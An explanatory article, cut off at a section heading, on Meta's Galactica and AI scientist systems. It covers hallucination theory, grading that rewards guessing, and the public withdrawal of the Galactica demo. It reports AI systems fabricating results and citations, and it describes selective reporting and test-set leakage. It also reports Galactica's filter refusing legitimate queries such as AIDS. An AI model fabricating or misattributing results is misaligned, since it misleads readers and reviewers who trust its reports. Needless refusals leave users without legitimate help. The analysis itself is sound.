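# Galactica and AI scientist systems: research papers that look sound but were not checked

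## What a research paper claims and what must stand behind it

In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model (a program trained to predict the next piece of text) built on a large collection of scientific writing. Meta withdrew the demo within days because it had produced fluent, confident-sounding but false science. From 2024 on, companies and university groups built AI scientist systems, which combine language models with other tools to propose an idea, run experiments and write a complete paper with little human help. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, released the best known of these, the AI Scientist. Other researchers have since audited such systems, often by comparing the papers with the work behind them.

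Scientific style is the structure, technical vocabulary, equations, references, figures and assured tone that make a text read as research. Scientific checking is the work that makes a claim trustworthy, such as running the experiment, tracing a number to its source, reading the cited paper, replicating the result or proving the theorem. Readers can see the style on the page but have to take most of the checking on trust.

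### One sentence and its conditions

Machine-learning papers often contain sentences like this invented one: "Our method improves accuracy by 2.1 points over the baseline [12]." Accuracy is the share of cases a program gets right, so the sentence might mean that the new method sorted 87.4% of some images correctly and an older method sorted 85.3%. The older method is the baseline, which the new one has to beat. The bracketed number refers to entry 12 in the reference list, presumably the paper that introduced the baseline.

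The sentence is true only if somebody ran the baseline under the same conditions as the new method, with the same data and a comparable effort at tuning. Copying the old score from the old paper is quicker, but then the 2.1 points may come from a larger training set or a longer run. Training also usually starts from random numbers, so the same code can give different scores each time, and a careful team runs each method several times.

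The score must also come from a clean test set, meaning data that has influenced neither the method nor the choice of which result to report. Programs of this kind learn from examples and can do well on ones they have already seen by storing them, so researchers divide their data. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, split a collection of film ratings 80/10/10 for an experiment they prepared for the AI Scientist. Researchers usually train the program on the large part, compare versions and settings on one small part (the validation set), and make the final measurement on the other (the test set).

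The 2.1 is the difference between two scores, and even a moderate-sized project produces hundreds. The authors have to take both scores from the right runs, subtract and round. Here, "run records" means the code, the logs (which a program writes line by line as it runs) and the result files that the work leaves on disk. Finally, the paper cited as [12] must exist and describe the baseline that the authors attribute to it.

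### Who sees the records

Most readers never see a paper's run records. Peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other researchers in the field to judge a manuscript, does little to change this. According to *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), journals and conferences primarily evaluate the final paper and only occasionally the code. Reviewers can object that an experiment is badly designed or a conclusion too strong, but they can rarely tell from the manuscript alone whether a reported number came from the run described.

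A preprint is a paper that its authors put online themselves, before peer review or without it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) released *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published their reworked account in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). AI research, including research on AI's failures, is largely released as preprints. The audit by Luo and colleagues, for example, had not yet passed peer review when Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* described it in January 2026.

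A colleague can ask a human author which run a number came from, which is an informal safeguard. Experiments run by software allow a different one, because the software can produce a complete record of what it did. In *Into the Unknown*, a test of AI systems on open scientific problems, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a submission as the paper, the code and the execution logs together. They tell each system in advance that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

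### How a language model writes the sentence

A language model takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After "John took his hat and", GPT-3 gave "left" a probability of 31%, "went" 19%, "coat" 13% and "put" 12%. The program picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes this loop as repeating until the model predicts a stop.

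The probabilities come from training. An automatic procedure goes through huge amounts of text and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text isn't labeled as true or false, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language.

Suppose a language model is continuing the text "Our method improves accuracy by". Sentences that open this way nearly always go on with a small number, a unit and a comparison, so a model trained on research papers will put high probability on a continuation of that shape. The preceding words give it very little reason to prefer 2.1 to 1.8 or 3.4, but it picks one anyway, without running a baseline. It can produce a reference in the same way, without opening a paper. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) made citation prediction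 a feature, with special markers that let the model supply a citation for any passage.

The usual word for what can result is hallucination, which OpenAI defines as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates. It is tempting to put this down to bad training text, but Kalai and colleagues show that some of it should appear even if the training text contains no errors at all. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and then imagine a sorting task. Half of the texts to be sorted come from the valid training distribution, half come at random from E, and the sorter has to tell which is which. Any language model can serve as the sorter: it counts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. The share of errors among the texts the model generates then has a floor:

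err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_sort is the share of texts that the sorter gets wrong. The term δ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the texts the sorter counts as valid, and it should be small after this stage of training. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when each right answer has many wrong alternatives. For a birthday, there are 364. So where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, a model that has learned the language well will still generate false ones. Errors in spelling and grammar become rare because these follow patterns, unlike birthdays. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues find that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should give false birthdays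 at least about 20% of the time.

A new experimental result is harder for a language model to report correctly than an obscure person's birthday. The birthday may appear once in the training text, but the accuracy of a new method does not appear at all. The model can report that accuracy reliably only if the results file is part of the text it is continuing. The correct number is then a likely next word, so next-word prediction does not prevent the model from writing a true sentence. Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming word-by-word generation itself for errors, since people also produce one word at a time. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language.

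Developers follow this first stage with further training meant, among other things, to reduce hallucination. It helps, but some of its incentives encourage hallucination. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training on their ratings can reward an assured tone even when the content doesn't justify it. Most tests of language models also give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. OpenAI illustrates this with SimpleQA, a quiz of factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered almost everything and had the slightly higher accuracy, with 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong.

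OpenAI concludes that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can decline to answer. That seems right for a quiz, but it is less clear how well declining works for an AI scientist system that must deliver a finished paper, since a results table with empty cells looks unfinished.

### Four faults

An invented number is the crudest way for the sentence about 2.1 points to go wrong. It can also mislead when every experiment really ran. Four faults need separate names, because different evidence exposes them:

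- A fabricated result is a reported result that no run produced. Nobody ran the baseline, and the model wrote 2.1 because a number belonged there.
- A misattributed number is one that some run produced but that the paper assigns to the wrong experiment, metric or run. The files do contain a gain of 2.1 points, on a different dataset.
- Selective reporting means trying several options and reporting the best without saying so. The system tested ten versions of the method, and the paper mentions only the one that gained 2.1 points.
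- Test-set leakage means letting data reserved for the final test influence the method or the choice of result. The system adjusted its settings against the test set until the gain reached 2.1 points.

Fabricated and misattributed numbers look identical on the page. Checking a number against the run records means finding out which run it belongs to, because a misattributed number does occur somewhere in the records and would pass a search for the number alone. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built the labels in *Beyond fabrication* around this point. Human annotators mark a number as traceable, as coming from the wrong source or as not found. The paper does not treat "not found" as proof that somebody made the number up, because a program may have computed the value and never saved it.

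Neither kind of search catches selective reporting. The 2.1-point gain is real, it is in the right file, and the paper describes the right run. But the paper leaves out the other nine runs, which changes what the number means. Suppose all ten versions are exactly as good as the baseline, and their measured gains are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one point. A single version will then show a gain of 2.1 points or more less than 2% of the time. The best of ten will do so about one time in six, and its gain will average about 1.5 points through luck alone. Researchers reported results selectively long before language models existed. One form of this is p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant.

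Leakage is sometimes visible only in the code, which shows what data the program used at each step. It can overlap with selective reporting. If the system ranked its ten versions by their scores on the test set, it committed both faults, and Luo and colleagues compare such after-the-fact selection to training on the test data. A result can be traceable to its records and still be affected by leakage. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which establishes that the records support a number but not that the experiment was sound.

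The systems and the main audits, by year:

- 2022: Galactica (Meta, November).
- 2024: the AI Scientist (Sakana AI).
- 2025: the AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana AI). Audits: Beel and colleagues (February), Luo and colleagues (September) and MLR-Bench.
- 2026: Audits: InnovationEval, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) (July), *Into the Unknown* (October) and *Beyond fabrication* (October).

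## How Galactica was built and why it wrote plausible falsehoods

Taylor and colleagues at Meta built Galactica to help scientists cope with the volume of new papers. In May 2022, arXiv, a large preprint server, received an average of 516 submissions a day. Search engines can find papers, but people still have to read and combine them. The researchers wanted a language model to store the literature and turn it into reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request. They also used Galactica on the paper that introduced it, to recommend missing citations and help write the abstract and conclusion.

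### A selected corpus

Developers of large language models usually gathered text from the web with little selection. Social media conversations made up half the training text of PaLM, a Google model from the same year. Taylor and colleagues objected that a model may repeat the misinformation in its corpus (the texts it learns from), which is a serious fault in a tool for science. They hypothesized that a smaller corpus of carefully chosen scientific text would give a more reliable model.

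Their corpus contained 106 billion tokens. Papers made up 83% of it, computer code 6.9%, and reference works such as Wikipedia and textbooks 6.5%. The rest was mostly databases of molecules and proteins, a small amount of filtered web text and some example tasks. The team removed duplicate passages. It also filtered one large collection of full-text papers, dropping journals whose articles attracted few citations and, because of concerns about quality, whole fields such as psychology, economics and history.

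These filters select papers by field and journal. They do not rerun experiments or trace numbers, so the corpus still contained whatever errors peer review had missed. About 40 million of the 48 million papers were included only as abstracts, which state a result with very little of the work behind it. The full texts were much longer, though, and supplied nearly 90% of the tokens from papers.

### Training without a library

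The team trained five models, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model processed 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 passes over the corpus. Repetition can lead a model to memorize its training text and get worse at predicting other text. Taylor and colleagues checked for this by testing the models on text left out of training. Predictions improved for four passes, and the team stopped when the largest model began to get worse at the start of the fifth.

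Galactica did not retrieve sources, so when it wrote about a paper, it had only its parameters and the immediately preceding text to draw on. Taylor and colleagues wrote that a model which stores information in its parameters can associate distant facts but may also blend them together, which they called hallucination. They acknowledged a strong case for adding retrieval but left it to future research, because they wanted to see how well the model could do with its parameters alone.

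Galactica could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the arXiv papers in its corpus averaged about 17,500 (35 billion tokens in 2 million papers). If it generated a paper of that length, it would have lost access to the description of the experiment long before it reached the conclusion.

### Markers for citations and for working

Taylor and colleagues rewrote every citation in the corpus as the paper's title and first author's surname, placed between opening and closing markers. After an opening marker, Galactica was very likely to produce text in the form of a title and surname, but no step checked it against a list of existing papers.

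A second pair of markers enclosed step-by-step working. Taylor and colleagues added these because people write down the main steps of a solution and do the smaller ones in their heads. Someone averaging 43, 29, 51 and 13 might write only "136/4 = 34". The addition is then missing from the text a model learns from, and they described such unwritten steps as missing data. Research papers have similar gaps. They seldom record the failed runs, the repeated measurements or the time spent finding out why a number looked wrong, so a corpus of papers contains little of the checking behind its results.

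To fill in some of the missing steps, the team prepared 21,543 problems with fuller working. These came to about 9 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the corpus. One example in the paper asks how much extra force it takes to lift a 35-millimeter needle off a water surface. The working rearranges the formula for surface tension, then gives a short program to calculate 0.0728 × 2 × 0.035, a line that runs the program, a line that reads the output, and the result, 0.0051 newtons.

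Running such programs on a computer would have been a real check, but Taylor and colleagues left that feature off in their experiments. They had found no need for it, and the model could also predict what a program would output. Galactica could therefore write a program, a statement that the program had run and a number in place of its output, when nothing had run. The markers still helped on average. On a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the largest model scored 41.3% with them and 35.8% without. But a reader could not tell from the text of any single answer whether its last number was calculated or guessed.

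### What the largest model got right in 2022

The following scores belong to the 120-billion-parameter model and are history. They do not describe current systems.

| Test | Questions | Galactica | Best alternative in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an equation, given its name | 434 | 68.2% | 49.0% (GPT-3) |
| Name the reference cited at a point in a real paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% (a search tool) |
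| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 817 | 26% | 21% (OPT, a general model from Meta) |

To test equations, the researchers gave the model an opening such as "The formula for Bessel's differential equation is:" and judged the result by hand. The model scored 68.2%, clearly better than GPT-3, which supports part of the case for a selected corpus. At that rate, a set of lecture notes with ten such equations would have about seven right on average. If errors were independent, the chance of all ten being right would be about 2% (0.682¹⁰).

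Errors probably weren't independent, because the scores differed greatly by subject. Galactica got 83.5% of the mathematical equations right and 36.4% of those from economics, a field that the team had filtered out of one of its full-text collections. The same calculation gives about a 16% chance of getting ten mathematical equations all right, and about a one in 24,000 chance for ten from economics. The test also covered only well-known, named equations, so it is weak evidence of how Galactica would do on an equation that a new paper needs for the first time.

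TruthfulQA comes closest to a direct test of the hypothesis about clean data. It measures whether a model's answers to questions on health, law, finance and other subjects are true. The smallest Galactica model scored 19%, and the largest, with nearly a thousand times as many parameters, scored 26%. Over the same range, the equation score rose from 0.5% to 68.2%. Because their corpus was curated, Taylor and colleagues concluded that data alone could not explain why language models struggle with TruthfulQA. The test is an imperfect measure of a scientific model, and they advised against using Galactica for general knowledge, but the result still counts against the hope that clean text would be enough to make a model truthful.

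### Citations that fit the pattern

Taylor and colleagues took passages from papers that the model had not trained on, cut each passage off just before a citation and asked the model for the reference. It gave the right one 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search tool they tested. On the easier task of naming the paper that introduced a given concept, it was right 51.9% of the time for machine learning and 69.1% for other fields.

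The Galactica researchers then tested whether the model simply cited famous papers. For every passage, they counted how often the real reference and the predicted one appeared in the corpus. They compared the two resulting distributions using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between their cumulative shares. Small models cited popular papers too often. This bias shrank as the models grew, but some of it remained even in the largest.

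This is a real improvement, but only in the predictions as a group. Shuffling the correct references for 30 passages so that each ends up at the wrong passage would leave the popularity profile perfect and the distance at zero, but every citation would be wrong. Galactica had a milder version of this problem. Its reference lists came to have about the right mix of famous and obscure papers, but at most points in the text the model still produced something other than the paper actually cited.

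At 36.6%, about 11 of 30 citations would match the reference actually used and about 19 would not. Some of the 19 may still be good references, since several papers can often support the same sentence. Others are real papers that do not support the sentence, and others do not exist. Taylor and colleagues do not give this breakdown for the largest model, but an experiment in their appendix gives a rough idea of it.

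For that experiment they trained two models with 6.7 billion parameters each. One learned citations as titles and the other as alphanumeric codes. Both then had to name the paper behind each of 1,705 machine-learning methods. The appendix divides the misses into "hallucinated" and "incorrect" without defining the labels. "Hallucinated" probably means that no such paper exists, and "incorrect" that the paper is real but the wrong one.

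| Mentions of the right paper in the data | Titles: correct / hallucinated / incorrect | Codes: correct / hallucinated / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% / 54.5% / 31.7% | 1.8% / 3.5% / 94.7% |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0% / 15.8% / 41.2% | 38.8% / 3.0% / 58.2% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% / 8.3% / 27.1% | 63.5% / 1.0% / 35.4% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% / 0.0% / 21.4% | 78.6% / 0.0% / 21.4% |

When Galactica cited papers by title, it often invented references if the correct paper was obscure, but not if it was among the most famous. Using codes instead nearly eliminated invented references, but when the correct paper had been mentioned only once, the model named the wrong paper almost 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues chose titles because titles gave more correct answers overall. Checking only that each reference exists would catch the invented papers but miss real papers cited by mistake. This matters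 for journals too, because fake references have since appeared in published papers.

Longer samples in the appendix are similar. One, a survey article on methods for learning from unlabeled data, is well organized and reads smoothly, but it cites "Caruana, 2017" for multi-task learning, which Rich Caruana described in a 1997 paper.

Taylor and colleagues listed verification as future work, writing of language models that "we need assurances that their generations are correct and factual". They called a layer of software for this critical to any practical application of these models, but the model behind the public demo still lacked one.

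### Why a well-trained model still produces errors

Three years later, Kalai and colleagues published the theory that best explains these results. According to their inequality, a model's rate of false output is at least twice the rate at which it misclassifies texts as valid or invalid, minus two small corrections. If the model misclassifies 15% of the texts and each correction is one percentage point, at least 28% of its output will be false.

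The factor of two is easier to understand with the two kinds of sorting mistake in view. Call the texts that the model accepts as valid, those with a probability above 1/|E|, likely and the rest unlikely. Since half of the texts to be sorted are errors, twice the sorting error is the sum of two shares: the share of all errors that the model finds likely, and the share of real, valid text that it finds unlikely. Each share forces the model to generate a corresponding amount of error:

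1. Suppose 10% of the possible errors are likely. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model generates.
2. Suppose 20% of real text falls in the unlikely group. A model that imitates real text well must also draw about 20% of its output from that group. Valid texts can fill only a little of this, since there are at most |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. Errors have to fill the rest.

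Adding the two amounts gives the inequality, and the allowance for valid texts in the second step is the correction |V|/|E|. The other correction, δ, measures how much the share of likely texts differs between the model's output and real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the likely texts by some common factor, then rescaling the total to one, would improve the model's predictions, and training would tend to find that change. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster whose average forecast of rain matches how often it rains.

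The second step closely resembles how Galactica cited papers. Researchers often cite obscure papers, so a model that imitates them must do so about as often. The shrinking gap between the popularity profiles indicates that Galactica increasingly did. But for any one passage, many obscure titles are plausible and only a few are suitable. If the model can't tell which are suitable, it will often cite the wrong one. Citing obscure papers at close to the human rate therefore gave Galactica's reference lists both a realistic mix and a high error rate.

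For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive their floor from a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a sample of anything, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be entirely new. Applied to training text, the share of facts that appear once indicates how often the model will face a question whose answer it never saw. The exact bound subtracts δ and two more corrections from this share. One depends on the number of possible wrong answers. The other depends on the number N of training examples:

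(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

This comes to about 12 percentage points with a million examples, which makes the bound weak, but only about 1.5 with a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate stays close to the share of one-off facts, so the bound can't be raised by much. Galactica's appendix is consistent with the theorem, since inventions were most frequent for papers mentioned once. But it doesn't test the theorem, which concerns the error rate over all questions, because it groups questions by how often the right answer occurs.

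Errors can also arise because a model cannot represent a pattern, even a simple one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" both end in "out of", so such a model must get the choice between "her mind" and "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Galactica could use far more context, up to 2,048 tokens, but nothing further back.

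False statements in the training text are another source of false output, and the only one that Galactica's selected corpus addressed. Selection can remove falsehoods a model would otherwise copy, but it does not give the model a way to pick the right title from many plausible ones.

### Why it does not say "I don't know"

A model could avoid all these errors by declining to answer. After the first stage of training, it will decline about as often as writers do in similar places in its training text. Researchers almost never write in a paper that they don't know which reference to cite, since they look it up or cut the sentence. A model trained on papers will therefore nearly always supply a reference.

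Later training could change this habit, but the usual tests discourage the change because they give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded this way and the tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

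They propose that test instructions include a confidence target t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75%, the formula gives 3 points, but the preprint prints 2.

Under this scheme, Galactica's equations would earn 0.682 − 0.318, or about 0.36 points per question, with a target of 50%, and −0.27 with a target of 75%. Its citations would earn −0.27 even with a target of 50%, if every mismatch counted as wrong, and a model that left every reference blank would have done better. This is unfair to Galactica in one respect, because nobody had told it about a penalty. But its developers used tests of recall, scored by the share of right answers, to find gaps in the corpus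 and decide what to add. Developers can raise such scores by adding knowledge, but not by teaching a model when to leave an answer blank. The grading argument fits later chatbots better, since they went through much more training after the first stage.

### Objections to the theory

Santosh Vempala, Kalai's co-author, described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". The quantities in the inequality are hard to measure for a real model, because nobody can list all the plausible false texts. The argument about grading has a weaker basis than the inequality. It shows that guessing raises scores under the usual grading and that this grading is widespread, but not how much of any particular model's hallucination comes from that incentive. Training the same model once with grading that rewards guessing and once with grading that doesn't would give better evidence.

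Another objection is that the earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, has no notion of truth apart from the training text, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. It defines a fact as anything the source of the documents can produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia is therefore a hallucination, even if it is correct. This would be a strange definition for science, since every real discovery would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version largely avoids the problem because it starts by dividing texts into valid ones and errors, and a true new statement can be valid. But it provides no way to find out whether a new statement is true, which is what a research paper is meant to establish.

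The theory also allows for models that never hallucinate, although some people have claimed that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in their sense and can't write a survey article. They cite other researchers who proved a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

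Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their framework that matter for whole papers. The first is that a long text counts as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a survey with one bad reference counts the same as a survey with thirty. They agree that degrees of error would be more natural for such texts. The second limit concerns search. Studies have found that giving a model access to sources reduces hallucination, and Galactica would probably have benefited from it. But when a search finds nothing useful, a model graded only on right answers still scores higher by guessing.

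## Why Meta withdrew the Galactica demo

On November 15, 2022, Meta put Galactica on a public website where anyone could use it. Papers with Code, a service for finding the code behind research papers, announced the model. Meta had bought the service in 2019, and its founders had since moved on to language models. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta advertised the model's ability to "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles, write scientific code" and more. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that a user could type some text and Galactica would generate "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything."

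The website also carried warnings. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025), a sociological study of the episode, lists three: the model could hallucinate, it favored whatever appeared often in its corpus, and its tone was highly confident. Ross Taylor, the Galactica paper's first author, later remembered four disclaimers about hallucination.

On Thursday, November 17, Papers with Code thanked the community for its feedback and announced that it was pausing the demo. LeCun added, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" Some accounts say that the demo lasted two days, and others, including VentureBeat and The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, say three. They agree on the dates but count differently, since the 15th to the 17th is two days but the demo was online for parts of three.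 Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* puts the takedown early on Thursday morning, so two days is closer to the running time.

The announcement gave no reason beyond the feedback. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it". In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor told Nathan Lambert that the true reasons would astonish people but that he wasn't sure he could discuss them. Public criticism is therefore the best-documented cause, though perhaps not the only one.

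### What users obtained

*Experiment with GALACTICA* (2022), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, contains two articles that Galactica generated for him on launch day, with his corrections. He first asked for a wiki article on an experiment to determine the gravitational constant, the number that sets the strength of gravity. Galactica instead described Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested two predictions of general relativity. The article named both predictions correctly, but then included a note telling readers not to confuse the experiment with Gravity Probe B.

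The article also attached invented events to real physicists. According to the article, Leonard Schiff was a graduate student at Princeton in 1960, received his doctorate in 1962 and became a professor at the University of Maryland. Davis found that Schiff had received his doctorate from MIT in 1937 and had never taught at Maryland. According to the article, Schiff and William Fairbank proposed a gyroscope experiment for an earlier mission, Gravity Probe A, and NASA canceled the mission in 1966 to save money. NASA in fact launched Gravity Probe A in 1976, and its experiment had nothing to do with gyroscopes.

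This was convincing because it named real people. Schiff did propose the experiment on Gravity Probe B, and Fairbank did work at Stanford, so looking up only their names would have reassured a reader. Even after a line-by-line check, Davis could not find out whether Fairbank had ever helped propose a gravity experiment.

Davis's second request was for an article on the transit of Venus. Galactica correctly defined it as Venus passing directly between the Earth and the Sun. It then credited the first recorded transit, in 362 BC, to the Greek astronomer Aristarchus, although nobody could have observed one before the telescope was invented. It also listed many other dates, including 18 between 1602 and 1639. Only two of those 18 (1631 and 1639) are real, because transits come in pairs eight years apart, with more than a century between pairs. Exact dates suggest that a writer has consulted a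 source, but the article contradicted itself by calling 1882 the last known transit and then mentioning the one in 2004.

A more technical example is Galactica's article on the "Solomonov-Russell paradox", a paradox that does not seem to exist. Galactica credited it to Solomonoff and Russell, and then to a 1970 article by Crick and Watson, who are famous for the structure of DNA. The reference list attributed that article's title to T. Toffoli and gave the year 1978, page numbers and a digital identifier. This appears to be a real book chapter, so the reference would have passed a check that it exists. The text cited the Church-Turing thesis, a real principle about what machines can compute, and restated its claims under the word "Formally". But it once gave the sum of 0.5 and 0.5 as 0.4, and it repeated whole passages almost word for word.

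The fourth example comes from a reader of a newsletter by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. Asked for a Wikipedia article on Tom Cruise's genetic code, Galactica wrote that Cruise had sued a Florida DNA-testing company in 2005 and that the two sides had settled for an undisclosed sum. The reader called all of it fictional. The laboratory technique in the article, amplified fragment length polymorphism, is real, and an undisclosed settlement is a familiar detail that is hard to check.

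Vice reported that other users found real researchers credited with papers and code repositories that did not exist. Marcus judged 85% of an article about himself to be false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). These examples don't establish an error rate for the demo, because people tend to post the most striking failures. Davis's two articles are less likely to have been selected that way, since he labeled them his first and second queries and recorded what was right in each, but they are still a very small sample.

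Taylor later partly explained the invented references. For the demo, the team had raised the model's temperature to 0.7, which improved the prose but made the citations worse. Temperature controls how often the program picks something other than the most probable next token. Suppose three titles have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and treat each title as a single token. At a temperature near zero, the program always picks the first. At 0.7, it raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales them to add up to one, which gives about 57%, 28% and 15%, so it picks one of the less probable titles 43% of the time. A lower temperature would probably have helped, but only where the model's first choice was right. In the paper's own test, most of the model's predicted citations did not match the reference actually used.

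### Offensive text and blocked subjects

Some complaints that week were about other faults. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, noted that the demo's incorrect information included profoundly racist content. This overlaps with false science, but the harm is different because a slur can do damage even when no reader believes the text around it.

Users also complained that Galactica refused some queries. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, got no results for "queer theory," "racism" and "AIDS." The site told users that their query had failed its content filters and to "keep in mind this is a scientific language model." At least the refusal on AIDS is hard to defend on scientific grounds, because AIDS has a large medical literature.

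Taylor told Lambert that the team had added the filter to prevent offensive output and that its false positives had offended people too. Blocking more words would have prevented some racist text, but Galactica would also have refused legitimate questions more often. A stricter filter would still have allowed the article on Venus, which contained no words it would look for.

### The critics' case

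Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote, in posts that Vice quoted. He warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes", even if no one had bad intentions. Researchers would use the text in real submissions, where reviewers would find the errors hard to detect. Scientists would be cited for papers they never wrote, and later authors would copy those citations into their own papers.

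The linguist Emily Bender made a more general objection, arguing in posts quoted by The Decoder that a language model has no access to truth, only to the distribution of word forms in its training text. The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline* went further and compared such models' reliability to that of a random number generator. That is an exaggeration, since Galactica got about two-thirds of the equations in its developers' test right. But this partial accuracy arguably made its errors more likely to mislead people than random output would be.

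Fake references have since appeared in published papers, which partly confirms Black's prediction, but Galactica probably did not produce most of them because it was public for only two days.

### The defenders' case

LeCun compared Galactica to a driving assistant. The model would save a scientist time by filling in text, suggesting references and building tables of results, but the scientist had to supply the substance and stay in control. He expected some scientists to use it in writing real papers with new and interesting science. He also pointed out that the long-predicted misuse of language models largely hadn't happened.

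That last point was somewhat persuasive in 2022. The Decoder, which took neither side, agreed that a flood of AI-written fake news had not appeared, even though similarly powerful models were freely available by then. It added that stopping work on Galactica would not solve the problem, because researchers would go on to use general language models that might be less accurate.

The lack of observed harm is weaker evidence than it looks. It partly reflects OpenAI's precautions, since the company had released GPT-3 in stages and with measures against misuse. LeCun's argument also concerns people who set out to deceive, while Black was worried about honest users who believe what they read. Those users' errors would surface slowly, if at all. The critics had shown that Galactica wrote falsehoods, but not that any of these had harmed anyone.

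Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, took a middle position in his letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022). He supported the researchers, found their work impressive and asked for less vitriol, but he would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the release, perhaps through trials with limited access.

Taylor conceded more than LeCun did. In a November 2023 post that Simon Willison (2023) quoted, he wrote that a team of eight was overstretched and released "a base model without checks". A base model has been through only the first stage of training. The team wanted to learn what scientists would ask, which would have helped with the later stages. Taylor complained that journalists had tested the model outside its domain, but added that the team should have known better.

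He has a point about Tom Cruise's genetic code, but his argument is much weaker for gravity experiments and the transit of Venus, which are clearly scientific subjects. In the later interview with Lambert, Taylor called the criticism "obviously overblown", and Lambert agreed.

### Whether the warnings were enough

A warning that a model may hallucinate applies to every answer, so it does not help a reader find the false sentence in a given one. A reader who took the warning seriously would have had to check each statement in the article on Gravity Probe B, as Davis did, and it would have been easier to read a reliable article instead. The warning also stayed on the website when a user copied the text elsewhere. Black thought a hint about possible hallucinations was not enough, partly because the text would end up in papers whose readers had never seen the demo.

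The advertising made this worse. LeCun said that many critics were using the tool for something it was not designed to do, and asked whether screwdriver makers should be expected to stop people from hammering nails with screwdrivers. Davis replied that the makers should at least not advertise them for that purpose. The demo's home page had suggested that he enter a title to get a wiki article, and he had done so. Shane made a similar complaint with a cartoon of a company that sells a cardboard box as a sophisticated robot and then blames the customer for expecting too much of it.

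Davis has the stronger argument. LeCun's description of Galactica as an aid for an expert who checks everything is reasonable and matches the warnings. But Meta had offered the public a tool that would produce finished articles and papers, and LeCun himself had promised a paper with relevant references in his launch post. The warnings amounted to advice not to rely on Galactica for the uses Meta advertised.

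Chartier-Edwards and colleagues similarly attribute the withdrawal to gaps between the model, its promotion and how people used the demo in public. They also suggest organizational causes. Meta had frozen hiring in May 2022, reorganized its AI research the following month and nearly halved its Responsible AI team between 2021 and 2022. These changes may help explain the missing checks, but there is no direct evidence that a larger team would have reviewed Galactica or stopped it.

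### Why ChatGPT fared better

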